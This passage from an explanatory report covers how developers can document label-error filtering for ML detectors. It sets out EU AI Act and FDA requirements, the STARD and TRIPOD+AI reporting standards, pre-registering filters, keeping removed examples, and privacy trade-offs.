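Creators are more likely to document something if the website's form has a field for it. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that about 90% of datasets stated their number of instances. Across four sites, 60% to 100% of datasets named their creators and 44% to 68% gave a purpose, but no more than 16% named a funder on any site. Some information was almost completely absent from sites whose forms had no field for it. Removal counts by class are probably rarer still, since these formats don't specifically require them. A developer can have the filtering script write the counts into the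 record, so that recording them doesn't depend on anyone's diligence.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets data requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, developers must have suitable practices for preparing data, including labelling and cleaning. Their training, validation and test sets must suit the system's purpose, adequately represent the cases it will handle and, "to the best extent possible", be complete and free of errors.

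Filtering can bring a dataset closer to being free of errors by removing wrong labels, but make it less complete by also removing valid examples of rare errors. Article 10 sets no method for weighing these two aims and no maximum share of wrong labels. It requires developers to identify data gaps and how to address them, which should include any gap that a filter creates. A non-binding summary above the legal text omits the phrase "to the best extent possible", so a developer who read only the summary might filter too aggressively.

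The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what a high-risk AI system's technical documentation must contain. Developers must describe, where relevant, how they selected, labelled and cleaned the data. They must also justify key design choices, describe trade-offs they made to comply with the AI Act, and explain why their performance metrics are appropriate. A developer who relies on F1 would therefore need to explain why it suits an application where misses and false alarms are not equally harmful.

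Annex IV also requires test logs and "all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible. These might include tests of detectors that the developer rejected, but the text is unclear. The annex does not mention removal counts, an audit of removed examples or a comparison with the full dataset.

These requirements do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets two starting dates:

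- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include education and employment
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices

Most systems on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining on a newly filtered dataset would count as such a change. The Commission can limit some requirements for products such as medical devices if existing product law gives equal protection. It has until August 2027 to specify where these limits apply.

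Many error detectors will never be high-risk. A bug detector for ordinary software probably won't be. A model that grades exams probably will be, and a radiology-report checker could be if it counts as a medical device.

Technical standards may eventually give more specific advice on data. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

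### US medical devices and diagnostic studies

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration, covers what manufacturers should submit when they seek permission to sell an AI-enabled medical device. They should describe how they cleaned the training data, including their criteria for excluding examples and how they treated missing data.

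For labels, the FDA recommends describing the annotators' expertise and instructions, how the manufacturer measured their consistency, and how it settled disagreements. Annotators should work without seeing one another's decisions. Manufacturers should also provide "a detailed plan for addressing incorrect data annotation", but they can choose whether to remove, correct or down-weight the examples. In the draft's section on data management, the FDA sets no acceptable error rate and doesn't ask for removal counts by class or results without the filter.

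The draft is stricter about test data, which manufacturers should process only in ways that match real use. For example, if a manufacturer excluded blurred scans from the test, the finished device would also have to screen them out. Developers should not have access to the test data while building the device, and the test data should generally come from different hospitals or clinics than the training data.

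The guidance won't be binding even when the FDA finalises it. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency made finalising it a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. It still appears to be a draft as of December.

Medical researchers also have reporting standards, which many journals ask authors to follow. STARD, the standard for studies of diagnostic accuracy, covers who was eligible, how participants moved through the study, and how the researchers handled missing or inconclusive results. Authors also have to distinguish thresholds they chose in advance from those they explored afterwards. A 2025 extension, STARD-AI, adds items on datasets and the AI test.

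STARD mainly covers the test, so researchers could follow it closely and still reveal little about how they filtered their training data. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 standard for prediction models, also covers development. It requires authors to describe data preparation and quality checks, and whether these were similar across social and demographic groups, but not to show how the model would have performed without the filtering.

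### Fixing the rule before the test

A developer who chooses a filter after seeing the test results can make a useless one look good. Suppose they try ten filters with no real effect, and chance makes the measured precision vary with a standard deviation of two points. On average, the best of the ten will look about three points better than it is. If they test each filter for significance at the 5% level and the results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

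The developer can try any number of filters on the items set aside for choosing thresholds, then run the final test once. If they run the final test on several filters, the record should include all the results, and the best-performing filter needs a new test.

Before the final test, the developer should write down:

- the filter and its cutoff
- the assumed costs and base rate
- the number of training runs
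- the smallest improvement that would justify filtering

In the running example, the developer could have decided in advance to filter only if it saved at least $100 per 10,000 items compared with the best detector trained on all the examples. Filtering saved only $9, so the developer would not have filtered. Storing this plan in a version-control system, which keeps a dated history of every change, makes it hard to rewrite the plan unnoticed.

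An audit may show that the plan is unsuitable, for example because a second source has much worse labels. The developer can still change the plan before running the final test, as long as the record includes the date and reason for the change.

US device regulation already has a procedure of this kind. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final, unlike the draft on data. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can describe future changes to an AI device in a plan and, once the FDA has authorised the device, make those changes without a new application for each one. An appendix to the FDA guidance gives example elements for data management, retraining and performance evaluation. A manufacturer that expects to filter new data every year could therefore agree on the filtering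 procedure with the FDA beforehand.

### Keeping the removed examples

A filter should mark examples as excluded instead of deleting them. For each one, the developer should keep the original label, any new label, the filter's score and the reason for the change. If a language model supplied the score, the developer should save the score itself as well as the prompt and model name, because the provider may later withdraw the model.

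Every version of the dataset needs its own number, and the record for each detector should include the version used to train it. Otherwise a colleague who finds that a detector misses one kind of error can't check whether the filter removed examples of that error.

Keeping the 1,294 removed examples also lets a developer reverse the decision. If the share of items with errors rose above the recorded 2.8%, the developer could retrain on the full set without having to collect and label new examples.

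There may also be a legal reason to keep the examples. The amended AI Act gives the Commission's AI Office the power to order companies under its supervision to retain data and documents needed to check compliance. Such an order can't recover examples the company has already deleted.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Removal counts take almost no work to produce, but audits can be expensive. The record above required about 440 label checks. At $3 each, the price of dismissing a false alarm, these would cost about $1,300, while the filter saves $309 per 10,000 items compared with the original detector. That is too much to spend on a detector that will process only 10,000 items, but little for one that will process a million. In a small project, the developer might check only 50 of the removed "error" labels. The European Union regulation will similarly let small and mid-sized companies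 use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping removed examples, which may include medical reports or private messages. EU data protection law generally forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it. The AI Act also requires companies that use sensitive data, such as health information, to detect and correct bias to delete that data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

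A developer can limit the conflict by restricting access, setting a deletion date and finishing the audit before then. After that date, the developer can keep the counts and audit results without the text, but nobody will be able to check whether the auditors were right.

Companies may also regard their filtering methods as trade secrets. Removal counts and test results reveal little about how a filter works, so a company can usually publish them while keeping its prompts and code private. This secrecy may be justified if people could use the details to evade the detector, as with a content-safety classifier. Readers then have to trust the description of the filter unless the company lets an independent auditor examine the full record in confidence.
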